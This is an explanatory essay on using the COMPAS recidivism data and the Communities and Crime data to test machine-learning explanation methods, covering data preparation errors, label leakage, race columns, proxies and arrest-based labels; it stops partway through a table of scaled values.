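# Testing explanation methods on the COMPAS and Communities and Crime data sets, and what the results say about race

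## The two data sets and why explanation research uses them

A machine-learning model takes facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, and makes a prediction. Its formula is often too complicated for anyone to see why a particular prediction was high or low, so researchers build explanation methods, which estimate which facts mattered and by how much. To test a new method, they need a model to explain and data to train that model. They often use two public data sets for this. COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and Communities and Crime holds statistics on towns and cities across the United States. Both include race, so a paper meant to test an explanation method often ends with a claim about how much some model "uses" race. The value of such a claim depends a good deal on where the data came from and what the researchers were asking.

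### Where the data came from

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment tool sold by Northpointe, now Equivant. It scores a defendant from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime, and its exact formula is not public. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of the tool along with the underlying files, which are now known as the COMPAS data. ProPublica wanted to find out how accurate the tool was and whether it was biased against certain groups, according to its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 with a pretrial assessment and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records from the county clerk's website, which introduced some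 errors. Each row is one defendant, with age, sex, race, criminal history, current charge and scores. The label, the column a model learns to predict, is usually a new arrest within two years.

Models trained on the COMPAS data usually predict new arrests, but not always. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compares six explanation methods, used seven columns on 4,937 defendants and took as its label whether the COMPAS tool had rated the person high or low risk. A model trained on that label imitates the tool, while a model trained on new arrests predicts what the police later did. Researchers call both "COMPAS", but an explanation of one model does not explain the other.

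Communities and Crime began as an aid to police departments. In *A data-driven software tool for enabling cooperative information sharing among police departments* (2002), Michael Redmond and Alok Baveja presented a program that lists communities similar to a given one. They developed it with the police of Camden, New Jersey, and Philadelphia. The aim was to help departments find others whose successes they could learn from. In *Can Information Technology Enable Police Departments to Think Strategically?*, Baveja and Redmond give an example in which the software lists Hartford, Connecticut, as a top match for Camden. Hartford had a higher rate of drug arrests and less murder and violent crime, so perhaps it had a drug enforcement strategy that Camden could copy.

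The Communities and Crime data set combines the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's crime figures for 1995. It has been free to download from the UCI Machine Learning Repository since 2009. The repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) lists 1,994 communities, with 122 columns to predict from and one label, the number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents. A second version, *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), has 2,215 communities, keeps the original units and offers 18 crime columns as possible labels. Each row in both versions describes a community rather than a person, so race appears only as a percentage of residents.

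The Communities and Crime data set includes many columns "so that algorithms that select or learn weights for attributes could be tested", according to its repository page. ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data to audit one product, and other people later turned the data into a general test bed.

### Four terms

A *feature attribution* gives each input column a number for how much it contributed to a model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes attribution as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 30 percent chance of default, compared with 20 percent for the average applicant. An attribution might divide the extra ten percentage points into plus nine for missed payments, plus four for a short time in the job, and minus three for savings.

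A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) gives a hiring example in which sex is the sensitive attribute because a model reaches different results for a man and a woman with the same qualifications.

A *proxy* is a column that carries information about a sensitive attribute without naming it. The standard example is the zip code, which Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) also give in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a lender who deletes the race column but keeps the zip code still has much of the information in the race column.

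Finally, a *research model* is a model that a researcher trains on one of these data sets, not the COMPAS tool itself. Similarly, someone who trains a model on past sale prices to predict house prices does not have the formula that a property website uses, even if the two give similar estimates. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, trained several models to approximate Amazon's product-ranking system, which outsiders cannot inspect. Two of them had the same accuracy, 69 percent, yet SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, ranked the columns differently for each. An attribution describes only the model it was computed on, and a research model that predicts as well as the COMPAS tool may still reach its predictions differently.

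### Why researchers keep using them

The most obvious reason researchers use these data sets is that they are easy to get. ProPublica put its COMPAS files and code online in *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. Communities and Crime is even easier to get, because the SHAP software package loads it with a single line of code.

The number of columns also matters for attribution methods. Many of them try to compute the Shapley value, which averages a column's contribution over all orders in which the columns could be revealed. An exact calculation needs a value for every subset of the columns, and *n* columns have 2ⁿ subsets. Seven columns of the COMPAS data make 128 subsets, few enough for a laptop to compute the exact answer quickly, so a researcher can check a shortcut against it. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao,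 2026) used 121 columns from Communities and Crime, which make about 2.7 × 10³⁶ subsets. This was the hard case among the paper's three data sets, the only one on which only approximate methods could run.

Researchers also use these data sets because their column names are easy to understand. Most people can judge whether "number of prior offences" is a sensible reason for a high risk estimate, but only specialists can judge a column of sonar readings. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), which aims to turn attributions into readable sentences, uses COMPAS and five other data sets for their "semantically meaningful features". Studies that show explanations to volunteers also need data that people can understand. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) uses COMPAS and a census data set mainly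 because the settings were "understandable and engaging for human participants".

Both data sets include information on race, and in both it is statistically related to the label. In COMPAS, ProPublica's counts imply that 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. The share of a group that has the predicted outcome in the data is its *base rate*. In Communities and Crime, the percentage of Black residents has a correlation of 0.63 with the violent crime rate. A model trained for accuracy can therefore improve its predictions by using race or a proxy for it, which gives explanation methods something to detect. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, says the fundamental merit of COMPAS and two similar popular data sets is that they come from human processes,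 record sensitive attributes and have different base rates across groups.

COMPAS is also famous. ProPublica reported that the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. The company disputed the analysis, and the argument made the tool the standard example of a possibly racist algorithm. Fabris and colleagues think this kind of fame gave researchers an incentive to try new ideas on the same data sets, which entrenched those data sets further.

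Researchers also choose these data sets because earlier papers used them. *It's COMPASlicated*, a critique of the practice by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, traces the popularity of the COMPAS data to this custom of comparing algorithms on the same data as before. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) took three data sets from an earlier explanation paper, processed them in the same way, and added COMPAS and a German credit file from two fairness projects. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took COMPAS and three other data sets from previous work on privacy attacks. The eight data sets in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), including Communities and Crime, all came from the SHAP package, the tool its method is meant to replace. Reusing data is reasonable,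 since two methods are hard to compare unless they are run on the same data. But it means that the presence of COMPAS in a paper is weak evidence that the researchers had a question about criminal justice.

Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found COMPAS in 81 of them, second only to a census data set called Adult. Communities and Crime appeared in 26, which ranked it fourth among more than 200 data sets, over 100 of which appeared only once. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), which surveys only methods for making classifiers fairer, found COMPAS in 166 publications, or 51 percent, and Communities and Crime was one of five other data sets that reached at least 10 percent. A smaller count in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) lists nine methods tested on COMPAS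 and six on Communities and Crime. Both data sets probably have much larger shares in the 2022 survey because papers on mitigation nearly always run experiments on tabular data, while Fabris and colleagues also included work on images and text.

All three surveys count fairness papers. The evidence that explanation research uses these data sets comes from individual papers, and new ones are still appearing. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), a study of why accurate models disagree on feature attribution, includes COMPAS among its data sets, with 7,214 rows and seven columns. A paper by Liu and colleagues on the 121 columns of Communities and Crime is dated 1 December 2026.

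### Three questions about one result

Suppose a researcher trains a model on the COMPAS data to predict new arrests, runs an explanation method on the model and gets a large attribution for race. This result could bear on at least three questions, each of which requires different evidence.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Whether an explanation is faithful is a question about software, and it applies equally to data about houses or mushrooms. Liu and colleagues test faithfulness by deleting the column that a method ranks highest, retraining the model, recording how much accuracy falls, and repeating the process. A steeper fall counts in the method's favour. Because the model is retrained each time, the test measures the information in the columns more than the workings of any one fixed model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*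 reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

One can test whether a model treats groups differently by comparing its outputs or errors across groups, as ProPublica did, which does not require attribution. Another approach, the counterfactual one, is to ask whether a defendant's score would have been different if the defendant's race had been different. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) includes a case study of this kind on the COMPAS data.

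The answers to these two questions can differ. Suppose a model flags everyone with three or more past arrests and has no race column. A faithful explanation would attribute nothing to race, because race is not an input. But Bao and colleagues cite Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three arrests meant little in a Black man's record there, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. The same record in a white man was a bad sign. In such a city, the model would flag many more Black men who pose no special risk. A model might also use race heavily to discount those arrests, and so narrow the gap. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes a more general warning that explanation methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

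Whether anyone was discriminated against depends on what others did to them. No court has used a research model, so nobody has been detained or released on its advice. The question does apply to the COMPAS tool, but Bao and colleagues point out that judges choose how to read a risk score and may ignore it, so even a flawless algorithm does not guarantee a fair decision. The label also makes the question harder to answer because it records arrests, not offences. With Communities and Crime, it is hard to say who the victim would be, because no row represents a person and no column records a decision about one. The repository's page for the unnormalized version repeats an FBI caution that using the figures even to evaluate communities is over-simplistic.

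Most papers that introduce an explanation method test faithfulness, or something close to it, even when race is central to the experiment. This is reasonable, since the method is their contribution. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt models that base their predictions on a sensitive attribute (race, in the recidivism case) but switch to a harmless-looking decoy column when probed with artificial inputs. In nine of ten experiments across recidivism and lending, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to altered copies of a case) ranked the sensitive attribute as most important no more than 5 percent of the time. The new method did so more than 89 percent of the time in every experiment. Because the researchers built the racial bias into the models themselves, these results are evidence about explanation methods, not about Broward County.

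Readers, though, often draw conclusions about discrimination from these results, and the way papers describe their data encourages this. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* introduces COMPAS as a data set known for exhibiting the racial bias of the COMPAS algorithm, which treats ProPublica's disputed conclusion as fact. When "race was the most important feature" appears a few pages after such a description, a statement about a research model reads as confirmation that the COMPAS tool is biased.

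## Preparing the COMPAS data: rows, labels and the race column

ProPublica released several COMPAS files, and anyone training a model on them must decide which rows to drop, which columns to use as inputs and which column to predict. Two studies that both report results "on COMPAS" can therefore cover different people, inputs and outcomes. These choices change how much race can improve the model's predictions, so they can also change the attribution that race receives.

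### From 18,610 people to 6,172

ProPublica first cut the data from 18,610 people to the 11,757 with a pretrial assessment, because Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold someone before trial. ProPublica discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, compared the published files and found that the later ones omit the people with the last 756 ID numbers, for no apparent reason. ProPublica also dropped 719 people because it could not find the case behind their score. Removing both groups, which overlap, leaves 10,331 people.

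ProPublica then wanted people it could follow for two years outside jail or prison. Its court records ran to 1 April 2016. The resulting file, compas-scores-two-years.csv, covers 7,214 people and is among the files other researchers use most. Downey counts 53 columns in it in *Predicting Crime*.

ProPublica made the version with 6,172 people for a regression that needed details of each defendant's current charge. It removed anyone whose arrest or charge date was more than 30 days from the date of their score, because the charge might belong to a different case. It also removed people with no clear score, no clear outcome, or a charge that was neither a felony nor a misdemeanour. Fabris and colleagues describe this filter as standard among later users, who can apply it by running ProPublica's published code.

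A paper's row count is therefore a clue to how its researchers prepared the data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* uses 7,214 rows, the full two-year file without the filter. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* uses 4,937, which is four-fifths of the 6,172 rows in the filtered data and so probably the training portion.

No filter removes the rows in which a mistyped name or date of birth attached one person's record to another person's score, because nobody knows which rows they are. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, about 140 to 400 of the 7,214 rows have a criminal history or an outcome that belongs to someone else.

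### The 998 people wrongly kept

The two-year file also has a larger fault, which Barenstein discovered by plotting the dates people received their scores. To follow someone for two years before 1 April 2016, ProPublica needed a score from 1 April 2014 or earlier. But it applied that cutoff only to people without a new arrest within two years, so it kept people scored after the cutoff if they were arrested again within that time.

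Two people might both receive their scores in October 2014. If police arrest one again in January 2015, that person stays in the file. If the other has no new arrest and only 18 months of follow-up, that person is dropped. Because of this rule, all 998 people in the file who were scored after 1 April 2014 have a new arrest.

With those 998 people included, 3,251 of 7,214 defendants (45.1 percent) had a new arrest within two years. Removing them lowers the figure to 2,253 of 6,216 (36.2 percent). Barenstein checked this with a survival analysis of all 10,331 people, which follows each person for as long as the records allow. The analysis estimated that 34 percent had a new arrest within two years, much closer to the corrected figure than to ProPublica's.

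The error affects only some of the statistics. In the table, "higher risk" means a COMPAS score of 5 or more, the cutoff ProPublica used.

| Statistic | ProPublica's file | Without the 998 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone with a new arrest | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Of people rated higher risk, share with a new arrest | 61% | 52% |
| Of people rated low risk, share without a new arrest | 69% | 76% |
| Of people without a new arrest, share rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 32.3% | 32.3% |
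| Of people with a new arrest, share rated low risk (false negative rate) | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Share of ratings that matched the outcome | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it depends only on people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the COMPAS tool had rated 62 percent of the 998 people removed as higher risk, almost the same as the 63 percent among the other people with new arrests. For the same reasons, the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants, for which ProPublica's article is best known, remains after the correction.

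Barenstein thinks the mistake may have limited practical importance, which seems right for the dispute over the tool's error rates. It matters more for research models. A model trained on the uncorrected file overestimates the rate of new arrests by about a quarter. An attribution method that explains how one defendant's prediction differs from the average will therefore start from an average that is about nine percentage points too high. One line of code can fix this by dropping everyone scored after 1 April 2014. ProPublica's 30-day filter does not correct the mistake, since the rate is still 45.5 percent in the 6,172 filtered rows.

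### Columns to keep and columns that leak the answer

Most of the 53 columns are not useful as inputs. Researchers usually keep some or all of eight: age, sex, race, the number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences (felonies, misdemeanours and others), and whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour. Barenstein points out that ProPublica computed age as of April 2016, so the ages in the file are between one and a little over three years higher than people's ages when they received their scores.

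Other columns leak the answer because they contain information about the outcome that nobody could have had at the time of the prediction. The worst leak comes from is_recid, which marks a new arrest at any time up to the end of the records. If the label is two_year_recid, which marks a new arrest within two years, a model that copied is_recid would be right 97 percent of the time, because the two columns differ for only 220 of the 7,214 people. The COMPAS tool's ratings match the outcome 65 percent of the time. An explanation of the copying model would correctly assign race almost no importance, but it would tell us nothing useful about risk.

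The columns that begin with "r_" describe the new offence, including its date, charge and case number, and those that begin with "vr_" do the same for a new violent offence. Both sets leak the label even if the model cannot use their contents, because they are mostly blank for people with no new offence. Fabris and colleagues list the meaning of three more columns, called start, end and event, as unknown. These are probably left over from ProPublica's survival analysis, which followed each person until a new offence or 1 April 2016. If so, they leak the label too.

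Because 998 people were wrongly kept in the data, dates leak the label. In Barenstein's breakdown by quarter, the rate of new arrests is 35 to 38 percent for people scored up to March 2014, 99 percent for the next quarter and 100 percent after that. A model that sees the score date can learn this pattern and be right about nearly everyone scored after March 2014. The date of entering jail works nearly as well, since 69 percent of defendants answered the COMPAS survey on the day they were jailed or the day after. A copy of the data distributed through the R Project, which maintains the statistical language R, includes the jail date as a numeric column alongside the two-year label. A model trained on that copy may rely heavily on the date unless the user removes the late rows. A faithful explanation would show this reliance, which comes from ProPublica's filtering rule.

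Duplicate columns cause a less obvious problem. The number of prior offences and the COMPAS score each appear in two identical columns. Shapley values split credit between columns that carry the same information. If prior offences would get ten points of credit as a single column and race would get six, keeping both copies can give each copy five points and put race at the top of the ranking.

Ready-made copies of the data do not necessarily solve these problems. The copy in mlr3fairness, a fairness package for R, includes both rearrest columns, the COMPAS score and the score's category. Anyone who uses one of these as the label and trains on all the other columns gives the model an input that reveals the label.

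### What the label records

The two most common labels are the COMPAS score category and a new arrest within two years. A model trained on the score category imitates the COMPAS tool, so an explanation of that model would be the same whether or not the people with high scores were arrested again. The tool plays no part in a model trained on arrests unless the researcher leaves the score among the inputs.

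ProPublica's file allows several versions of each label, and they divide defendants very differently.

| Label | People with the label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score high (8 to 10) | 1,403 of 7,214 | 19.4% |
| COMPAS score medium or high (5 to 10) | 3,317 of 7,214 | 46.0% |
| New arrest within two years | 3,251 of 7,214 | 45.1% |
| New arrest at any time in the records | 3,471 of 7,214 | 48.1% |
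| New arrest within two years, without the 998 | 2,253 of 6,216 | 36.2% |

The labels "medium or high" and "new arrest within two years" disagree for 2,498 people, more than a third of the file. The tool rated 1,282 people as higher risk who had no new arrest, and 1,216 as low risk who did have one. The two labels are easy to confuse because the shares of people they apply to are within one percentage point of each other.

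Class shares also affect how to read a model's accuracy. If only a "high" score counts as high risk, a model that calls everyone low risk is 81 percent accurate without using any column, compared with 55 percent if the label is arrest within two years. When the label is rare, accuracy can therefore fall much less in tests that delete a column and measure the drop.

Explanation papers differ in which label they use and in how clearly they state it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* uses the tool's rating, so 19 or 46 percent of the two-year file has the label, depending on whether medium scores are grouped with low or high ones. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* also uses the COMPAS score as its outcome, which is the natural choice for an audit of the tool. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*,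 tested whether six explanation methods work equally well for different racial groups. They name race as the protected attribute but do not say which column is the target label, so the share with the label could be anywhere from 19 to 48 percent. The omission does not undermine their method, because they study the quality of explanations, but a reader cannot tell whether the models they explained were predicting arrests or COMPAS scores.

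Some users get their label from software without choosing it. Responsibly, a Python toolkit, sets the label to is_recid, which means a new arrest at any time. This introduces its own small distortion, because the records cover more than three years for someone scored in January 2013 but only two for someone scored in March 2014.

The score is the right label for studying the COMPAS tool, but an attribution to race is then hard to interpret. The tool's survey has more than 130 questions, and Fabris and colleagues note that ProPublica's data lacks several of the factors the tool considers, including drug problems, education and work, and age at first conviction or other court finding. If the missing answers differ between racial groups, a research model can use race as a partial substitute for them. An explanation method will then attribute some of the score to race even if the tool's formula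 has no race term. Two-year arrests are the better label for studying who gets arrested again, once the 998 rows are removed.

Neither label matches the legal question in a pretrial hearing. Bao and colleagues point out that courts accept only a few reasons for holding someone before trial, including preventing flight and preventing violent crime. The two-year label counts any new criminal offence that led to a jail booking, even if the arrest came after the original case had closed.

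### The race column

ProPublica took its race categories from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classifies defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "Other" (343 people). In the two-year file, 51 percent of defendants are Black and 34 percent are white. Fabris and colleagues put Hispanic defendants at about 9 percent, Asian defendants at 0.5 percent and Native American defendants at 0.2 percent, or about a dozen people. Researchers can't conclude much from a group that small, so most papers compare Black defendants either with white defendants or with everyone else.

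"Hispanic" is an awkward entry in this list because the US census treats it as an ethnicity, recorded separately from race. A person can be Hispanic and Black, or Hispanic and white, but the sheriff's column allows only one answer. A Black Cuban American in Broward County could appear under either heading, and we can't tell from the data how often each happened. Researchers who compare Black defendants with "all others", as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does, put Hispanic defendants in the same group as white ones. Melissa Hamilton wrote *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of risk scores that focuses on Hispanic defendants, partly because earlier researchers had shown so little interest in them.

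According to the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, it is also unknown whether the race entries reflect how defendants described themselves. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice data in which officers' entries for race were inconsistent for every group except people recorded as Black. If Broward County's records are similar, the Black category is fairly reliable, but the line between white and Hispanic depends partly on which officer filled in the form. An attribution to this column is therefore an attribution to the sheriff's classification, which may differ from how defendants see themselves and how a judge sees them.

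Despite its faults, the race column is related to the label. The base rates below come from ProPublica's published counts. The corrected figures exclude the 998 people Barenstein identified.

| Group | New arrest within two years | Base rate | Without the 998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,901 of 3,696 | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| White | 966 of 2,454 | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| All others | 384 of 1,064 | 36.1% | 28.0% |

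The correction lowers every rate by eight or nine points but barely changes the gap between Black and white defendants, which stays at 12 to 13 points. The relative gap grows, with the Black base rate rising from 1.31 times the white one in ProPublica's file to 1.42 times after the correction. The ratios a paper reports will therefore depend on whether its researchers corrected the error.

These are raw rates, not adjusted for age or criminal record. The 12-point gap is why race could be useful to a model, but the gap alone doesn't show how much any particular model relies on race. Race may add little to a model that already has the age and criminal record columns, but may add a lot if the model has few other columns.

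Dai and colleagues divide each data set into a "majority" and a "minority" group. Black defendants are the majority in the COMPAS data, though Black people are a minority in the United States, so a reader has to check which group is which before drawing any conclusion.

### Arrests are not offences

ProPublica counted someone as a recidivist if a new criminal charge led to a jail booking. It left out traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes from before the score. The label therefore misses people who commit another crime without being caught, and it counts people arrested by mistake as recidivists. According to the COMPAS datasheet, the data also exclude new offences and earlier criminal records from outside Broward County.

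These errors would mostly add noise if they fell evenly on everyone, but they may not. According to the summary by Fabris and colleagues, the most common charge among the new offences is possession of 20 grams or less of cannabis. Whether possession leads to an arrest depends largely on whether police search the person carrying it. Suppose that half the residents of each of two neighbourhoods carry cannabis at some point over two years, and that police catch 40 percent of those carriers in the first neighbourhood and 20 percent in the second. The arrest rates are then 20 percent and 10 percent, although people behave the same in both places. A model would be right to predict more arrests in the first neighbourhood, and a faithful explanation would attribute that prediction to whichever column identifies the neighbourhood, which may be race if the two differ in racial make-up.

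One common response is to use only violent crime, on the theory that police pursue serious offences more evenly. But Bao and colleagues cite research that found arrest rates for violent offences also vary with attributes of the offence, including race. Researchers in other fields ask people in confidence what they have done and add the answers to official records. ProPublica's data include no such answers, so nobody can use them to measure how far arrests differ from offences.

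Policing shapes the inputs as well. The number of prior offences is usually among the most useful columns, and it records past encounters with police and courts. A third of the 6,172 defendants have no prior offences, the median is one, and the highest count is 38. Where police arrest one group more readily, its members have longer records, which is the point of Mayson's remark about New Orleans, and they are also more likely to be arrested again. The input and the label are then skewed in the same direction, so prior offences will look like an excellent predictor in any test that uses the same data. Testing on held-out rows does not fix this, because those rows also depend on police arrests.

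Bao and colleagues add that people make many judgement calls before a researcher opens the file. An officer chooses the booking charge, for example, and someone decides whether a conviction for an act since decriminalised should still count. The COMPAS survey asks defendants whether there is much crime in their neighbourhood, and their answers may depend on what they have learned to think of as crime.

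### People held in jail

People in jail have little opportunity to commit a new offence outside, so the data cannot show what a detained person would have done if the judge had released them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes we can observe.

ProPublica partly addressed the problem by counting only time outside jail and prison. People without a new arrest stayed in the file only if they had two full years of such time. This removes many people who served long sentences, particularly those scored late. Barenstein estimates that among people without a new arrest, about 88 percent of those scored in mid-January 2014 had two full years outside, compared with 71 percent of those scored at the end of March. People with a new arrest did not have to meet this requirement, so some imbalance remains even without the 998. It appears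 to be small, since moving the cut-off back to mid-January 2014 gives a rearrest rate of 36.3 percent, compared with 36.2 percent from the simpler correction.

Judges' decisions can also distort comparisons by race. Suppose judges detain Black defendants at a lower level of apparent risk than white defendants. The Black defendants they release will then have a lower rearrest rate than they would have had under equal treatment, because more of the riskier ones are in jail. If judges are instead more lenient with Black defendants, the rate will be higher. To tell which happened in Broward County, researchers would need to know who was released before trial, but Fabris and colleagues found no clear record of this in the data. Researchers have to guess from the dates people entered and left jail, and different guesses produce different groups of "released" defendants.

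## Preparing the Communities and Crime data: what its race columns measure

In the COMPAS data, race is a single column with one entry per person. Each row of Communities and Crime describes a community instead, and 16 of its 122 predictive columns refer directly to race, covering the racial make-up of residents, the incomes of different racial groups and the racial make-up of the police. Many other columns are correlated with these. Researchers have to decide which columns count as race before they can measure how much a model uses it, and their choices vary widely.

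### Where the rows come from

For each community, the data set combines data from the 1990 census, the 1990 police survey and the FBI's 1995 crime counts, so the inputs are about five years older than the label. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a community had to appear in both the census and the crime data to be included. The smallest has 10,005 residents, so villages and small towns are absent. Each row contains the predictive columns, the label and five columns for identification, such as the community's name.

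The violent crime rate combines murders, rapes, robberies and assaults. Disputes in some states over how to count rapes left many communities without a usable total. The standard version leaves these communities out, but the unnormalized version keeps them, and 221 of its 2,215 rows have no violent crime rate. Removing those rows leaves 1,994, the same number as in the standard version.

The losses are concentrated in the upper Midwest. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, many of the affected communities are in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. Le Quy and colleagues count 46 states in the standard version, while the unnormalized one has 48 (including Washington, DC), so two states are probably missing entirely. A model trained on the 1,994 rows has little data from the upper Midwest, and its attributions may not hold there.

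Twenty-two police columns are blank for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities because the police survey, LEMAS, covered only departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones. Most researchers delete these columns. *Communities and Crime Data Set*, a ready-made copy in the R fairness package fairml, leaves them out and has 1,969 rows.

Deleting incomplete rows instead would be a mistake. In the copy of the UCI Machine Learning Repository's unnormalized file on OpenML, a site for sharing data sets, only 111 of the 2,215 rows are complete, and all of them are communities whose police took part in the survey. Its columns also have numbers instead of names, so users have to look up which ones concern race.

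The number of officers in drug units is missing for 1,675 communities, but the percentage of officers in drug units is missing for none and has a median of zero. Someone probably filled the blanks in the percentage column with zeros. If so, any community with a value above zero was in the police survey, and so usually has a large police department. The column's correlation of 0.35 with violent crime may then have more to do with city size than with drug policing. The fairml copy keeps this column, and so does anyone who deletes only the columns with missing values.

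### Which columns are sensitive

The table sorts 42 of the 122 predictive columns into six groups and gives their published correlations with the violent crime rate. A correlation runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Group | Columns | Correlation with violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Racial shares of residents | 4 | White -0.68, Black 0.63, Hispanic 0.29, Asian 0.04 |
| Income per person, by race | 6 | Black -0.28, Hispanic -0.24, white -0.21, Asian -0.16, other -0.13, Native American -0.09 |
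| Racial make-up of the police | 6 | Black 0.54, all minorities 0.49, Hispanic 0.12, Asian 0.10, white -0.44, racial match with residents -0.46 |
| Immigration and language | 12 | From -0.24 (speak only English) to 0.30 (do not speak English well) |
| Age | 4 | From 0.06 (aged 12 to 21) to 0.15 (aged 12 to 29) |
| Family structure | 10 | Children born to never-married parents 0.74, children living with two parents -0.74, divorced residents 0.55 |

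Whether all of these are sensitive attributes is a matter of judgement. Most lists of sensitive attributes include race and age but not family structure. But three family columns correlate more strongly with violent crime than any racial share does: the two in the table (0.74 and -0.74) and the percentage of families with two parents (-0.71). A model trained for accuracy is therefore likely to rely on them.

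The column blackPerCap gives the average income of a community's Black residents, not how many there are. The median community is 2.9 percent Black, and the most common value of blackPerCap in the unnormalized version is zero, probably because the census had no Black incomes to average. The highest average income for Native American residents is $480,000, which presumably describes a handful of people. An attribution to one of these income columns could therefore reflect a real difference in earnings, or only that a group is tiny or absent.

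The police columns describe employees, and their correlations come from only 319 communities, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The immigration columns include pairs with almost identical names. PctImmigRecent is the percentage of *immigrants* who arrived in the last three years, while PctRecentImmig is the percentage of the whole *population* who did. A town with ten immigrants, all new arrivals, would have 100 percent in the first column and close to zero in the second.

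### Why deleting the race columns leaves race in the data

Racial groups in the United States differ on average in income, housing and family structure, which makes many of the remaining columns proxies for race. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, measured how strong those proxies are.

They deleted the columns that measure race directly and all columns with missing values, which left 90. (That is the number one gets by removing the racial shares, the incomes by race and the incomplete police columns.) They then trained a linear model to predict the violent crime rate. Such a model multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results:

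ŷ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉₀x₉₀

Yeom and colleagues looked for parts of this sum that track race. A *component* P keeps some share of each term, from none to all of it:

P = α₁β₁x₁ + α₂β₂x₂ + … + α₉₀β₉₀x₉₀, with every α between 0 and 1

They gave each component P two scores. Its *association* is the squared correlation between P and race, which they defined as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. Its *influence* is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's predictions. A component that scores high on both is a proxy for race that strongly affects the model's predictions.

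The single column most closely related to race had an association of 0.73. A component built from 58 columns had an association of 0.85, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.92, and an influence of 0.34. One can therefore estimate a community's racial make-up quite accurately from columns that don't record race. A linear model trained to predict race from the same 90 columns would fit at least as well as this component, because Yeom and colleagues searched only within a model of crime.

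Deleting one or two more columns would not help much. Yeom and colleagues tested what happens if a company or agency can justify using one column, so that proxies based on it no longer count. In this data set, exempting any single column made little difference, because the other columns could form a proxy nearly as strong.

They also found that race had a squared correlation of 0.48 with the actual crime rate but 0.65 with the model's predictions, and concluded that the model amplifies the bias in the data. I would expect some increase even if the model did not overstate the relationship between race and crime.

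Predictions are more closely related to race than the actual crime rate is, because they leave out the part of the rate that the columns can't explain, and that part has little to do with race.

*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a study of crime in city wards, also reports that several kinds of model still treated groups unequally after training without the sensitive columns. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) removed not only the racial shares from Communities and Crime but also the incomes by race, the police columns, and the age and immigration columns, which left 72 columns. They still needed a penalty during training to stop average predictions from varying with a community's demographic make-up, and the method that reduced this variation the most lost a lot of accuracy.

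When a model has no race columns, attribution methods give the credit that race might have received to columns such as family structure. Even when the model includes race, these methods differ in how they divide credit among correlated columns.

### What the scaled values mean

The standard version scales every numeric column to a range from 0 to 1 and rounds the results to two decimal places. Values more than three standard deviations above a column's mean become 1, and values more than three below it become 0. Researchers can convert the scaled values back, at least approximately, using the means and standard deviations of the unnormalized version.

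| Scaled value | Approximate original value |
|---|---|
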